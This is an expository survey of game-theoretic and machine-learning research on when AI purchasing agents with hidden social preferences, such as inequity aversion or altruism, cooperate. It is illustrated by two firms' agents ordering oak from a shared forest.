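# Cooperation between AI agents whose social preferences their deployers cannot observe

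## What it means to deploy an agent whose social preferences are hidden

An AI agent is a program that makes decisions, often over many steps, for a person or organisation, its deployer. When agents with different deployers meet in a market, a negotiation or a shared project, what each deployer gains depends partly on how the agents weigh the other side's interests. Economists use the term "social preference" for a disposition to choose as if other parties' payoffs, or the gap between payoffs, mattered in themselves. They have measured such preferences in people for decades. Training an agent with machine learning can give it a similar disposition, which the deployer cannot observe directly.

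Suppose that two furniture makers, A and B, buy oak from the same small forest, each through an agent. If both agents order moderately, the forest keeps up its yield. If one orders as much as it can, its firm has a good season and the other goes short. Firm A knows what a load of oak is worth to it (its material payoff, which excludes any concern for others), what instructions it gave its agent, and what the agent has ordered so far. It does not know whether its agent would give up profit to leave oak for B or to stop B from getting ahead, because the agent has not yet faced that choice. Firm A knows even less about B's agent, only its orders and perhaps which company built the underlying model. Firm B has the same gaps in its knowledge.

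### Hidden from whom

The agent's own deployer, the other deployers and the other agents all lack this knowledge, for different reasons.

A deployer sees what its agent does, but the same behaviour can have several causes. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study settings in which several people each have an agent acting for them. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car's objective gives the motorway 6 points and the beach road 2, less a penalty for congestion if both cars take the same road. The passengers have their own preferences. It is a failure of control if a car takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the view, and a failure of cooperation if the two cars jam the same road. Either failure can come from differing objectives or from a lack of ability, such as when a car cannot work out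 the best route. Similarly, when Firm A's agent over-orders, the firm cannot tell from the order whether the agent puts no weight on B's supply or has misjudged how fast oak grows.

A could learn more about its own agent by testing it, but B would not have the results. If A simply assured B that its agent is considerate, that would be weak evidence by itself, because every firm would like its suppliers and rivals to believe this whether or not it is true. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) makes a similar point about vehicles from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

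The agents themselves have even less information. During an interaction, B's agent sees A's orders and deliveries but not what they are worth to A. Mohamed and colleagues note that many methods for training cooperative agents avoid this problem by giving each agent the others' rewards (a reward is the number a learning agent receives to indicate how good an outcome was), which works in simulation but rarely outside it. In their own method, each agent learns a model that predicts its own rewards, then applies that model to what it sees others do. If the agents value things differently, the model estimates what the observer would have gained in the other's place. B's agent might therefore misjudge A's profit on a load of oak by assuming that A has B's margins.

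Economists call an agent's hidden preferences its type. A published test report could tell B's managers the type of A's agent, but B's agent might still not take it into account during a negotiation.

### Dispositions that nobody specified

A company can build an agent without knowing how it treats others. Developers train language models on very large bodies of text and then adjust them to give useful answers. Neither step has to include a decision about how much a purchasing agent should care about a rival's supply, but what the text implies about people and their motives can still affect what the agent does.

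In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one open model, Qwen3-32B, on four sets of synthetic documents built from the same 1,625 situations in which people use AI. The sets differed only in the main motive they ascribed to the users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or getting the task done. They then placed single copies in simulated groups of five that drew on a common resource over twelve months. One copy trained on the exploitative documents was enough to make all 15 groups exhaust the resource early, whereas 14 of 15 groups lasted with one copy trained on the helpful documents. Scores on standard benchmarks were broadly similar across the four versions, so a firm that chose its purchasing agent by those scores would have had no warning of the difference.

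These document sets were far more one-sided than ordinary training text. Kumar and colleagues found that the model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when exploitative documents made up only 1 percent of the training text, but that result is separate from the collapse of the shared resource.

A milder imbalance can also grow during training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers, varying the share that matched the majority view of one demographic group from 0 to 100 percent. On questions covered by the training, the models' direct answers favoured the better-represented group more than the data did, under all five sequences of training methods tested. Letting the models reason before answering removed much of this excess, but they still favoured that group. Smaller models trained on their outputs picked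 up the same preference, even when the training tasks contained no opinion questions, so a firm that buys a small model may inherit the leanings of a larger one the firm has never used. Survey opinions are not weights on payoffs, and it remains unknown whether generosity or envy would grow in the same way.

### Preference as a pattern in choices

Sourbut and colleagues treat a preference as a ranking of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, so an agent can have social preferences without feeling anything. An agent is envious in this sense if it gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the payoff of somebody who is ahead.

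A preference ordering can be written as a formula only if it is consistent, and experiments can test whether it is. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) describes an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which people divided tokens between themselves and another person at exchange rates that varied between decisions. Almost everyone chose consistently, so a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, could describe their choices. About 30 percent equalised the money, 20 percent maximised a weighted sum of both payoffs, and nearly half kept practically everything. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to AI models' choices about risk, not about other parties' payoffs. It checks which consistency conditions each model's choices satisfy, then fits a utility function, which shows some degree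 of risk aversion in every model.

A single choice is weaker evidence than it looks. As Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out, an agent may cooperate out of concern for the other player, because it expects cooperation in return, or because it has a mistaken picture of its opponent. The models that Kumar and colleagues trained on exploitative documents show how far beliefs can matter. In a trust game, a player may send part of 10 dollars to a partner; the amount triples, and the partner may return some of it. Facing a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, these models sent 8 cents on average to a person and 7.19 dollars to a random device with the identical record. Simple reluctance to part with money would have shown up in both cases. (In a second model,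 OLMo, the gap was smaller, 1.5 against 3.5 dollars.)

The setting can also hide a preference completely. Fehr and Schmidt observe that people who give up money for fairness when bargaining with one other person act as if they were wholly selfish in competitive markets, because no single trader can make the result fairer at a cost they would accept. So if A's agent has spent a year bidding in open timber auctions, its record is a poor guide to how it will treat B.

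### The games

Researchers study social preferences with a few standard games. In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The parties can make a single simultaneous choice or act over many steps. Mohamed and colleagues use a game of the second kind, in which somebody has to clean a river, without direct reward, so that apples keep growing for everyone.

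In a public goods game, each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. Each unit contributed returns less than one unit to the contributor but more than one unit to the group as a whole, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing.

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between itself and another player. The other player must accept the division, so fear of a refusal cannot explain a gift.

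In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Both receive their proposed shares if the second player accepts, and nothing otherwise.

The last two games are most useful together. In the experiments with people that Fehr and Schmidt review, most ultimatum offers are between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time. Dictators give away only 10 to 25 percent on average. Much of the apparent generosity in ultimatum offers is therefore caution about rejection, and someone who saw only those offers could not tell a generous proposer from a cautious one.

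In its simplest form, the oak case is a prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma with two players and two moves. If both agents cooperate by ordering moderately, each firm earns 3. If both defect by ordering all they can, each firm earns 1. If only one defects, its firm earns 5 and the other earns 0. Whatever B's agent does, A earns more if its agent defects (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same holds for B, so two agents that maximise material payoff both defect and each firm earns 1.

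### Three ways to write a social preference down

Let x be the material payoff of the agent's own deployer and y that of the other. The best-known formula comes from an article of 1999, where Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, define inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The agent ranks outcomes by U. The weight α applies when the agent is behind and β when it is ahead, so at most one of the two terms is nonzero. With β = 0.5, an agent that is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other party, since the gift costs it one dollar and narrows the gap by two. With α = 4, an agent that is behind will pay a dollar to reduce the other party's payoff by $1.25.

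In the oak case, an agent with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5 gets 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 if it defects alone, less than the 3 from joint restraint. If the other agent exploits it, it gets 0 − 0.8 × 5 = −4.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and never larger than α. They believed that some people like being ahead, which would make β negative, but left them out because such people had virtually no effect on the outcomes of the experiments under study. These judgements are about people in laboratories, and nothing in an agent's training guarantees that they carry over. A deployer should therefore allow for an agent whose β is negative or larger than its α.

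The altruism weight is simpler. It is the share, here λ, of an agent's concern for payoffs that goes to the other party's payoff:

U = (1 − λ)·x + λ·y

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 0.5 counts both payoffs equally. At λ = 0.25, defecting alone is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75. The table gives both calculations for all four outcomes.

| Outcome for the agent | x | y | Inequity aversion (α = 0.8, β = 0.5) | Altruism weight (λ = 0.25) |
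|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It defects alone | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| The other defects alone | 0 | 5 | −4 | 1.25 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both agents depart from selfishness, but in opposite directions. If B's agent is going to hold back, the inequity-averse agent prefers to hold back too, while the mildly altruistic one still prefers to take the oak. If B's agent is going to over-order, the altruistic agent would rather go short (1.25 against 1), but the inequity-averse agent ranks going short as by far its worst outcome. Whether cooperation follows depends on the sizes of the weights and on what the agent expects its partner to do. The numbers rank outcomes for one agent only. The −4 doesn't measure distress, and multiplying a whole column by ten would describe exactly the same agent.

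Psychologists more often use social value orientation, an angle that expresses how an agent weighs its own payoff against others' payoffs. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, calculate it from six choices, each along a range of paired payoffs between 15 and 100:

angle = arctan[(mean given to the other − 50) / (mean kept for oneself − 50)]

An agent that keeps 80 and gives 70 on average has an angle of arctan(20/30), or about 34 degrees, which Murphy and colleagues class as prosocial. Their prosocial range runs from 22.45 to 57.15 degrees. They class angles above that range as altruistic, those from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive.

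Work on learning agents often uses the angle to set an agent's preferences rather than to measure them. Mohamed and colleagues multiply the agent's own outcome by the cosine of the angle and the average outcome of the others by its sine, so 0 degrees means pure self-regard and 45 degrees means equal weight. The tangent of this angle equals λ/(1 − λ), so the angle is another way of writing the altruism weight λ. The measured angle is coarser. An agent that maximises the weighted sum makes the same six choices for every λ between 0.3 and 0.5, so its measured angle is always about 37 degrees, although the corresponding settings run from 23 to 45 degrees. An agent that only minimises inequality also has a measured angle of about 37 degrees, so a deployer who knows only the measured angle does not yet know which formula describes the agent.

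Firm A's questions build on one another. The first is when two agents will cooperate if neither knows the other's preferences. The next are which preferences A should want in its own agent and whether training can instill them. To find out which preferences the agent has, A can use elicitation, which gives the agent menus of simple choices in which nobody else acts. It can also use inverse-game estimation, which infers the preferences that best explain the agent's moves in a game, but that method requires some account of choice precision, which is how reliably the agent picks the option its preferences rank highest. A also needs to know how language-model agents have treated one another in experiments, and which payments, penalties or contracts still work if it never learns the type of B's agent. Finally, A has to judge how much of this is well enough established to rely on when deploying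 its agent in the forest.

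## When agents with unknown preferences will cooperate

The simplest case is a single season in which the agents of Firms A and B each place one order at the same time, so neither sees the other's order first.

### How much fairness is enough

Suppose that A's agent is inequity-averse and expects B's agent to cooperate. Its utility is 3 if it cooperates too and 5 − 5β if it defects, so it cooperates if

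3 ≥ 5 − 5β, that is, if β ≥ 0.4

*Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) gives the general rule for a prisoner's dilemma. For an agent to cooperate, its weight β must be at least the gain from exploiting a cooperative partner (here 5 − 3 = 2) divided by the resulting gap between their payoffs (here 5 − 0 = 5). The threshold therefore depends on the market's payoffs. If exploitation earned A only 4, β would need to be at least 0.25, and if it earned 9, at least about 0.67.

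The weight α matters only if B's agent defects, because A's agent is never behind a cooperative partner. If B's agent does defect, A's agent gets 1 from defecting and −5α from cooperating, so it defects however large its β is. Altruistic agents behave differently. Against a cooperator, an agent with altruism weight λ gets 3 from cooperating and 5(1 − λ) from defecting. Against a defector, it gets 5λ from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

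| A's agent | If it expects B's agent to cooperate | If it expects B's agent to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects | Defects |
| Inequity-averse, β below 0.4 | Defects | Defects |
| Inequity-averse, β above 0.4 | Cooperates | Defects |
| Altruistic, λ below 0.2 | Defects | Defects |
| Altruistic, λ between 0.2 and 0.4 | Defects | Cooperates |
| Altruistic, λ above 0.4 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

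An altruist (an agent with λ above 0.4) needs no information about its partner to cooperate, but a selfish partner will take 5 every season and leave the altruist's deployer with nothing. A "fair" agent (an inequity-averse agent with β above 0.4) does what it expects its partner to do, so it cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate.

Suppose two fair agents each have α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. Each gets a utility of 3 if both cooperate, 2 if it defects alone, 1 if both defect and −4 if it cooperates alone. Their fairness makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, since an agent that switched to cooperation by itself would fall from 1 to −4. The agents therefore have to coordinate on one of the two.

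The agents may not settle on the better equilibrium without help, because neither firm's agent has grounds to be sure that the other is fair. Fehr and Schmidt argue that in a public goods game where players can punish each other, full contribution by everyone is a natural focal point, even for players who choose independently, because it is the only equilibrium that is both efficient and symmetric. Mutual cooperation in the oak case is also efficient and symmetric, but their argument assumes that each agent takes the other to be fair.

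### Fair agents that doubt each other

Let p be the probability that A's agent assigns to cooperation by B's agent. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, its expected utilities are:

- from cooperating, 3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4
- from defecting, 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1

Cooperating is at least as good if 7p − 4 ≥ p + 1, so p must be at least 5/6. For other weights, the condition in the oak case is

p ≥ (1 + 5α) / (5α + 5β − 1)

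A larger β lowers this threshold. For a fair agent, a larger α raises it. With α = 2 and the same β, the threshold is 11/12. If α is at least as large as β and β is below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, the threshold is always above 2/3. A fair agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect will therefore defect in this game.

Such doubts can prevent cooperation even when most agents are fair. Suppose that 80 percent of purchasing agents have these weights (α = 0.8, β = 0.6), the rest are selfish, and every agent knows the proportions. At best, all the other fair agents cooperate, which makes p equal to 0.8. That is less than 5/6, so every agent defects and every firm earns 1, even though four in five agents would cooperate if they were sure their partner would too. If 90 percent of agents were fair, they could cooperate, but only if each expected the other fair agents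 to cooperate at least about 93 percent of the time.

The problem gets worse in groups. In the public goods game that Fehr and Schmidt analyse, let m be the return to each member from one unit contributed. Members with m + β below 1 never contribute. The others can keep contributing only if the share of their fellow members who are selfish is below (m + β − 1)/(α + β). With m = 0.5 and the weights used above, that limit is 1 in 14, so a single selfish firm would stop the others from contributing in a group of five, and they could keep contributing alongside one only in a group of more than fifteen. In the laboratory experiments with people that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 percent of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the last round. A strong dislike of being behind (a high α) makes cooperation harder in this game, but it helps if members can punish each other afterwards, because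 an agent with a high α will give up some payoff to reduce a free rider's.

Letting B's agent see A's order before placing its own removes part of the uncertainty. A fair second mover copies what it sees, so A's agent no longer has to guess what B's agent expects and only has to estimate the probability q that B's agent is fair. A fair first mover gets 1 from defecting, whereas cooperating gives it 3 with a fair partner and −4 with a selfish one, so it cooperates if q is at least 5/7. A selfish first mover gets 0 instead of −4 when its partner exploits it, so it needs less confidence in its partner and cooperates if q is at least 1/3. Moving in turn doesn't always make a fair agent more willing to cooperate. Applied to the oak payoffs, Duffy and Muñoz-García's result implies that an agent with β above 0.8 needs less confidence in its partner when both order at the same time, because it dislikes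 exploiting a cooperator so strongly.

### Selfish agents that cooperate

Firms that share a forest will normally order more than once. Suppose they order every season forever, and each agent values a payoff next season at δ times the same payoff this season. This discount factor can also represent the probability of another season. Suppose also that both agents are selfish, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

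If A's agent keeps cooperating, it earns 3 every season, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later season, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, if δ ≥ 0.5

Two agents with no concern for each other can sustain cooperation if there is at least an even chance of another season and they do not otherwise discount the future. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi write in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* that earlier research explained cooperation in indefinitely repeated dilemmas mainly by this kind of strategic self-interest.

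An agent that cares somewhat about fairness needs less patience to cooperate. An agent with β = 0.2 would still defect in a single season, but exploiting its partner is worth 4 to it instead of 5, so it can sustain cooperation over repeated seasons with a discount factor δ of only 1/3. In general, an agent with β below 0.4 needs δ to be at least (2 − 5β)/(4 − 5β).

Under the rule of permanent retaliation, one misread delivery ends cooperation for good. Nothing ensures that the agents will adopt the rule, either, since defecting every season is also an equilibrium. If the agents are patient enough, almost any pattern of orders that gives both firms more than 1 on average is an equilibrium too. The theory of endless repetition therefore shows that selfish agents can cooperate, but it doesn't predict that they will.

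### What a small chance of a cooperative partner can do

If selfish agents know that their contract ends after, say, 1,000 orders, the argument that they will cooperate seems to fail. Both defect on the last order, since no retaliation can follow. Both therefore defect on the order before it, since nothing they do then can change what happens on the last one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier order, back to the first.

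Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that this chain of reasoning fails if one player has a slight doubt about the other. In their first model, B's agent assigns a small probability ε to A's agent being able to play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. A's agent is actually selfish and can play any strategy. Kreps and colleagues set mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1. On that scale, defecting alone is worth 2 in the oak case, and cooperating alone −0.5.

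If A's agent departs from tit-for-tat, it reveals that it is selfish. Both agents then reason backward from the last round, so they defect in every remaining round and earn 0.

B's agent has a reason to risk cooperating. If both agents have cooperated so far and n rounds remain, it can cooperate until A's agent defects and defect afterwards. This plan earns 1 per round if A's agent is a tit-for-tat player, and loses 0.5 at most once if it isn't. The plan is therefore worth at least εn − 0.5, which is large when n is large.

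A's agent can keep its total payoff close to B's throughout the game by imitating tit-for-tat. If it defects on a cooperative partner, it gets 2 immediately and nothing more. Kreps and colleagues prove that imitation is better when enough rounds remain, and with the oak payoffs their formula requires more than 6/ε + 2.

If ε is 0.1, that means 62 rounds. In any equilibrium where no other equilibrium is better for both agents, neither agent defects while more than 63 rounds remain, so the first 937 of the 1,000 orders are moderate. The limit depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the contract, so longer contracts have a larger share of cooperative rounds. The limit is also loose. In one of the paper's examples, the formula allows for ten rounds with defections, although defection should occur only in the last round.

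Cooperation can survive on even less doubt. B's agent may know that A's agent is selfish, but if A's agent isn't sure that B's agent knows, it keeps up the imitation and B's agent keeps cooperating. Cooperation ends only when the selfishness of A's agent is common knowledge, meaning that both agents know of it, know that the other knows, and so on without end. A public test report proving that A's agent is selfish could therefore destroy cooperation that both firms were profiting from. Doubt about the length of the contract can also help. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible with a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds.

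A deployer is more likely to wonder whether the other agent is fair than whether it follows a fixed rule like tit-for-tat. In Kreps and colleagues' second model, which is closer to this situation, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as β above 0.4 implies in the oak case. Cooperation until the last few rounds is again an equilibrium, but only if both sides are uncertain. If everyone knows that one of the players is selfish, both defect throughout. Even mutual uncertainty doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a fair player cooperates only if it expects the other to do so. A suspicion that some agents simply reciprocate therefore supports cooperation better than a suspicion that some are fair.

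Duffy and Muñoz-García study the case in which one player is known to be fair and the other player's type is known only to itself. Suppose B's agent is the one known to be fair, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, and there are two seasons. If B's agent thinks it at least 5/6 likely that A's agent is fair, there is an equilibrium in which A's agent cooperates in the first season whatever its type. A selfish agent then defects in the second season and earns 3 + 5 = 8, instead of the 5 + 1 = 6 it would earn by defecting from the start. Because both types cooperate in the first season, B's agent learns nothing about A's agent's type from that cooperation, which is a problem for anyone trying to infer preferences from repeated play.

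The deceived firm, B, still earns more than it would have if its agent had known that it faced a selfish partner. B earns 3 in the first season and 0 in the second, whereas with that knowledge both agents would have defected twice and B would have earned 2. B's agent would nevertheless prefer mutual defection, because falling behind in the second season brings its total utility down to 3 − 4 = −1. Here an inequity-averse agent would give up some of its payoff to learn its partner's preferences, even though its deployer is better off if it doesn't know them.

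The evidence from people fits the reputation argument fairly well. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well. Duffy and Muñoz-García report that in that experiment 86 percent of participants cooperated in the first of ten rounds, more than half still did until round six, and almost nobody did in the last. The argument rests on the assumption that somebody could be a tit-for-tat player. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, derives this uncertainty from an evolutionary model.

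### Agents that learn

The agents in these arguments work out an equilibrium and play it. Learning agents instead adjust their behaviour in response to their results, so their eventual behaviour depends on their initial behaviour and how they adjust it.

Under a simple learning rule, each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to cooperate and makes the best choice given that belief. It raises the belief when the partner cooperates and lowers it when the partner defects. Suppose two fair agents each cooperate only when this belief is above 5/6. They will settle on cooperation if both start above that threshold and on defection if both start below it. If starting beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, both agents would start above the threshold in one pair out of 36 and below it in 25. In the other ten pairs, the result would depend on which agent changed its belief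 faster.

Game theorists call a game with this structure a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or each gather food alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone does badly. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) defines the general form by ranking a player's four payoffs from highest to lowest: hunting together, gathering while the other hunts, gathering while the other gathers, and hunting alone. Only the middle two may be equal. The utilities of two fair agents in the oak case (3, 2, 1 and −4) meet these conditions.

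Peysakhovich and Lerer asked whether someone who controls only one of the learners can improve the result. They gave that learner an altruism weight λ. They proved that the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting grows with either agent's λ. If either agent's λ is high enough, learning leads only to joint hunting.

Their two-player experiments show why. Hunting together paid 2, gathering always paid 1, and they varied the payoff from hunting alone. If that payoff is −4, a selfish learner hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 5/6 likely to hunt. A learner with λ = 0.5 also considers the harm to a partner left hunting alone, so it hunts if it thinks that probability is at least 5/12. Its partner then meets a hunter more often and learns to hunt too. In the experiments, one prosocial learner helped almost as much as two.

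Results in larger groups and richer games were mixed. With five agents in a star-shaped network, a prosocial agent at the centre greatly improved the chance that everyone would hunt, but when every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's return, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs in small grid worlds. One prosocial agent helped in a harvesting game where plants were worth more to both players if they waited for them to ripen. Random early moves often led to ripe plants, and an agent could easily learn to wait once its partner did. One prosocial agent helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearest agent. That agent usually ran into the stag alone and learned to avoid it before the pair had ever caught one.

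These results date from 2017 and come from small networks trained from scratch. They also depend on the game being a stag hunt and on the partner being able to learn. As Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and if the partner does not adapt, the agent does better by being selfish. The oak case is a stag hunt only if both agents are fair. If B's agent is selfish, A's agent cannot teach it to cooperate in a series of separate one-season games, however patient A's agent is.

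Over longer periods, learning and selection can also undo cooperation that agents would sustain if they calculated their best strategies. In the simulations in Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), other strategies eventually exploited and wiped out cooperation, although partial cooperation sometimes flourished for long periods first.

### Learning the customs of an existing population

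A's agent may also join a market where the other agents already cooperate by some convention. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) examines how much a newcomer must observe before it can cooperate with members of an existing population. Two agents play a game with a fixed number of rounds, and each knows only its own payoffs. The newcomer has records of earlier games between members of the population.

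Loftin and colleagues assume that the members are consistent and compatible. A member is consistent if, over the whole game, it does nearly as well as it would have by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight, whoever its partner is. Members are compatible if any two of them do about as well together as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players. For example, members might use their first few moves to signal their types, then play an agreed equilibrium, and fall back on a cautious learning rule if the partner doesn't follow the custom.

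They measure the newcomer's success by its altruistic regret, which is the partner's shortfall and not its own:

altruistic regret = sum over all rounds of (partner's payoff in the benchmark equilibrium − partner's actual payoff)

The benchmark is the equilibrium with the lowest payoff for the partner, chosen from those where no other equilibrium is better for both players. If two fair agents defect for ten rounds when they could have cooperated, the altruistic regret is 10 × (3 − 1) = 20 on the oak case's utility scale.

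In the oak case, altruistic regret is a poor guide to the deployer's interests if the partner is selfish. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, so the benchmark is 1 per round and a newcomer that always defects has no altruistic regret. A newcomer that lets its partner exploit it scores even better, because the partner gets 5, but the newcomer's own deployer gets 0. Loftin and colleagues expect that in practical cooperation tasks, what is good for the partner will usually be good for the newcomer too. Where their interests conflict, a deployer would have to check its own payoff separately.

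The results depend on which assumptions hold:

- If members are consistent but not compatible, there are populations for which even unlimited records are not enough. The members may have settled into bad outcomes themselves, so there is no good custom to learn.
- If they are compatible but not consistent, a partner may punish one wrong move for the rest of the game. The newcomer has to imitate the handshake perfectly, and with N possible actions and k opening rounds, the number of different openings it must have seen grows at least in proportion to N²ᵏ. For two actions and ten rounds, there are about a million possible openings.
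- If they are both, the newcomer can still fail the handshake. With uniformly random types and records of half the possible openings, it fails in about half of its games when k is ten. In the worst case, it then never finds out what its partner wants.

With both assumptions, the newcomer need not imitate a member for the whole game. Loftin and colleagues propose that it do so only at the start, for long enough that the pair reaches a good pattern of play. The newcomer then sticks to a strategy chosen so that the partner's best reply serves the partner, on average, at least as well as that pattern. A consistent partner will adapt to this strategy, because a consistent agent does nearly as well as any fixed action would. The number of records needed for their guarantee grows exponentially with the length of the imitation period but not with the length of the whole game.

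The number of recorded games given by the formula is still large. With two actions, two types and five rounds of imitation, it takes about 36 million games to reduce the error from imperfect imitation to 0.1, when payoffs per round range from 0 to 1. Imitating every round of a 100-round game would take more than 10⁶⁰. These numbers are enough for any population that meets the assumptions, but far fewer games might be enough for one with simple customs.

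The method also requires every record to include both agents' types as well as their moves, and the firms in the oak case don't know the types. Firm A could collect years of orders and deliveries from the forest without learning any agent's type.

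## Which preferences deployers have reason to choose

Firm A chooses an agent, which then chooses how much oak to order. The firm wants to earn as much as it can, but the agent acts on its own preferences, which may include some concern for B. A can sometimes earn more with an agent that doesn't share its priorities.

Suppose each season is a separate game, both firms have fair agents (α = 0.8, β = 0.6) that cooperate with each other, and A considers switching to a selfish agent. If B's agent can see that A has switched, it defects, and A's earnings fall from 3 to 1. If it can't see the switch, it keeps cooperating, and A's earnings rise from 3 to 5. A therefore has reason to keep its fair agent if others can see the agent's preferences, and reason to replace it if they can't.

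### Selection by results

Firm A can end up with a selfish agent without thinking about preferences. It might try several agents and keep the one that earns the most. If many firms do this, the most profitable preferences spread even though nobody has identified them.

Economists have studied this process since 1992, when Güth and Yaari introduced the "indirect evolutionary approach". In these models, individuals act on their preferences, but their material success determines which preferences become more common (Wang and Wu, 2026, *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*). For purchasing agents, success is the deployer's earnings, and a type becomes more common when firms renew or copy it.

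Suppose that a share p of the agents in a large market are fair and always cooperate, while the rest are selfish and always defect. Each agent meets a random partner and can't see its type. On average:

- a fair agent earns 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- a selfish agent earns 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

The selfish agent earns 1 + p more, so it does better whatever the mix of types, and its advantage is largest when nearly all the other agents are fair.

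This difference can change a market quickly. Suppose each type's share of the market changes after each season in proportion to its earnings relative to the average. If 90 percent of agents are fair at the start, fewer than half are fair after four seasons and about 5 percent after seven. Average earnings fall from 2.89 to 1.16 over the same period.

Fair agents that consider how likely their partner is to cooperate would stop cooperating sooner. With the weights above, a fair agent cooperates only if it is at least 5/6 sure that its partner will. The share of fair agents drops to 84 percent after one season and 75 percent after two, when they all start to defect. Every agent then earns 1, so firms have no reason to prefer either type.

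### Visible and hidden preferences

The same contrast between visible and hidden preferences holds in many other games. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models a large population whose members are randomly paired to play a game with a limited number of actions. Members may have any preferences over the outcomes, including ones unrelated to material payoffs. Each pair plays an equilibrium given their preferences and what they know, and preferences that earn higher material payoffs become more common. An outcome is stable if a small group of entrants with different preferences can't upset it by earning more than the incumbents.

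If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in this model means giving the highest payoff two players can get when both use the same strategy. To see why, suppose that all the incumbents in the oak market defect, and that a few agents enter that are indifferent between all outcomes. Any behaviour is consistent with indifference, so the entrants can defect against incumbents and cooperate with one another. Both players earn 1 in any match involving an incumbent, but entrants earn 3 when they meet each other. The entrants do better on average than the incumbents, so mutual defection isn't stable.

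If nobody can see anyone's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which is the game selfish players would play. If all the incumbents cooperate, defection earns 5 against them instead of 3, so an entrant that always prefers to defect will do better than they do. The incumbents can't treat the entrant differently, because it looks like everyone else. The same argument applies to any behaviour that isn't an equilibrium, since by definition some other action earns more against it.

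Dekel and colleagues also show that every strict equilibrium is stable when preferences are hidden. An equilibrium is strict if any player that changes its action alone earns less. Rare entrants that behave differently almost always meet incumbents, so they earn less in almost every match. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the oak game, and it is strict, so it is the only stable outcome when preferences are hidden.

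Other work on hidden preferences reaches similar conclusions. Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, proved that the overall distribution of behaviour in the population must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied finite populations and allowed more than two players to interact at once. They found that selfish preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments, meaning they take over from any starting mix.

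Making preferences visible does not protect every fair agent. Suppose an entrant openly cooperates 90 percent of the time, chosen at random, and defects the rest. A fair agent with the weights above still prefers to cooperate with it, because 90 percent is above the 5/6 threshold for cooperating. The entrant earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, which is more than the 3 that fair agents earn from each other. The theorem only describes what a stable outcome must look like if there is one, so an agent that tolerates occasional defection can still lose ground.

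### A little information about types

Agents may have some information about each other's preferences, perhaps from a leaked test report. Dekel and colleagues found that, for outcomes where players don't randomise, both conclusions still hold when preferences are almost always visible or almost always hidden. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium can become unstable if there is even the slightest chance that players see each other's preferences.

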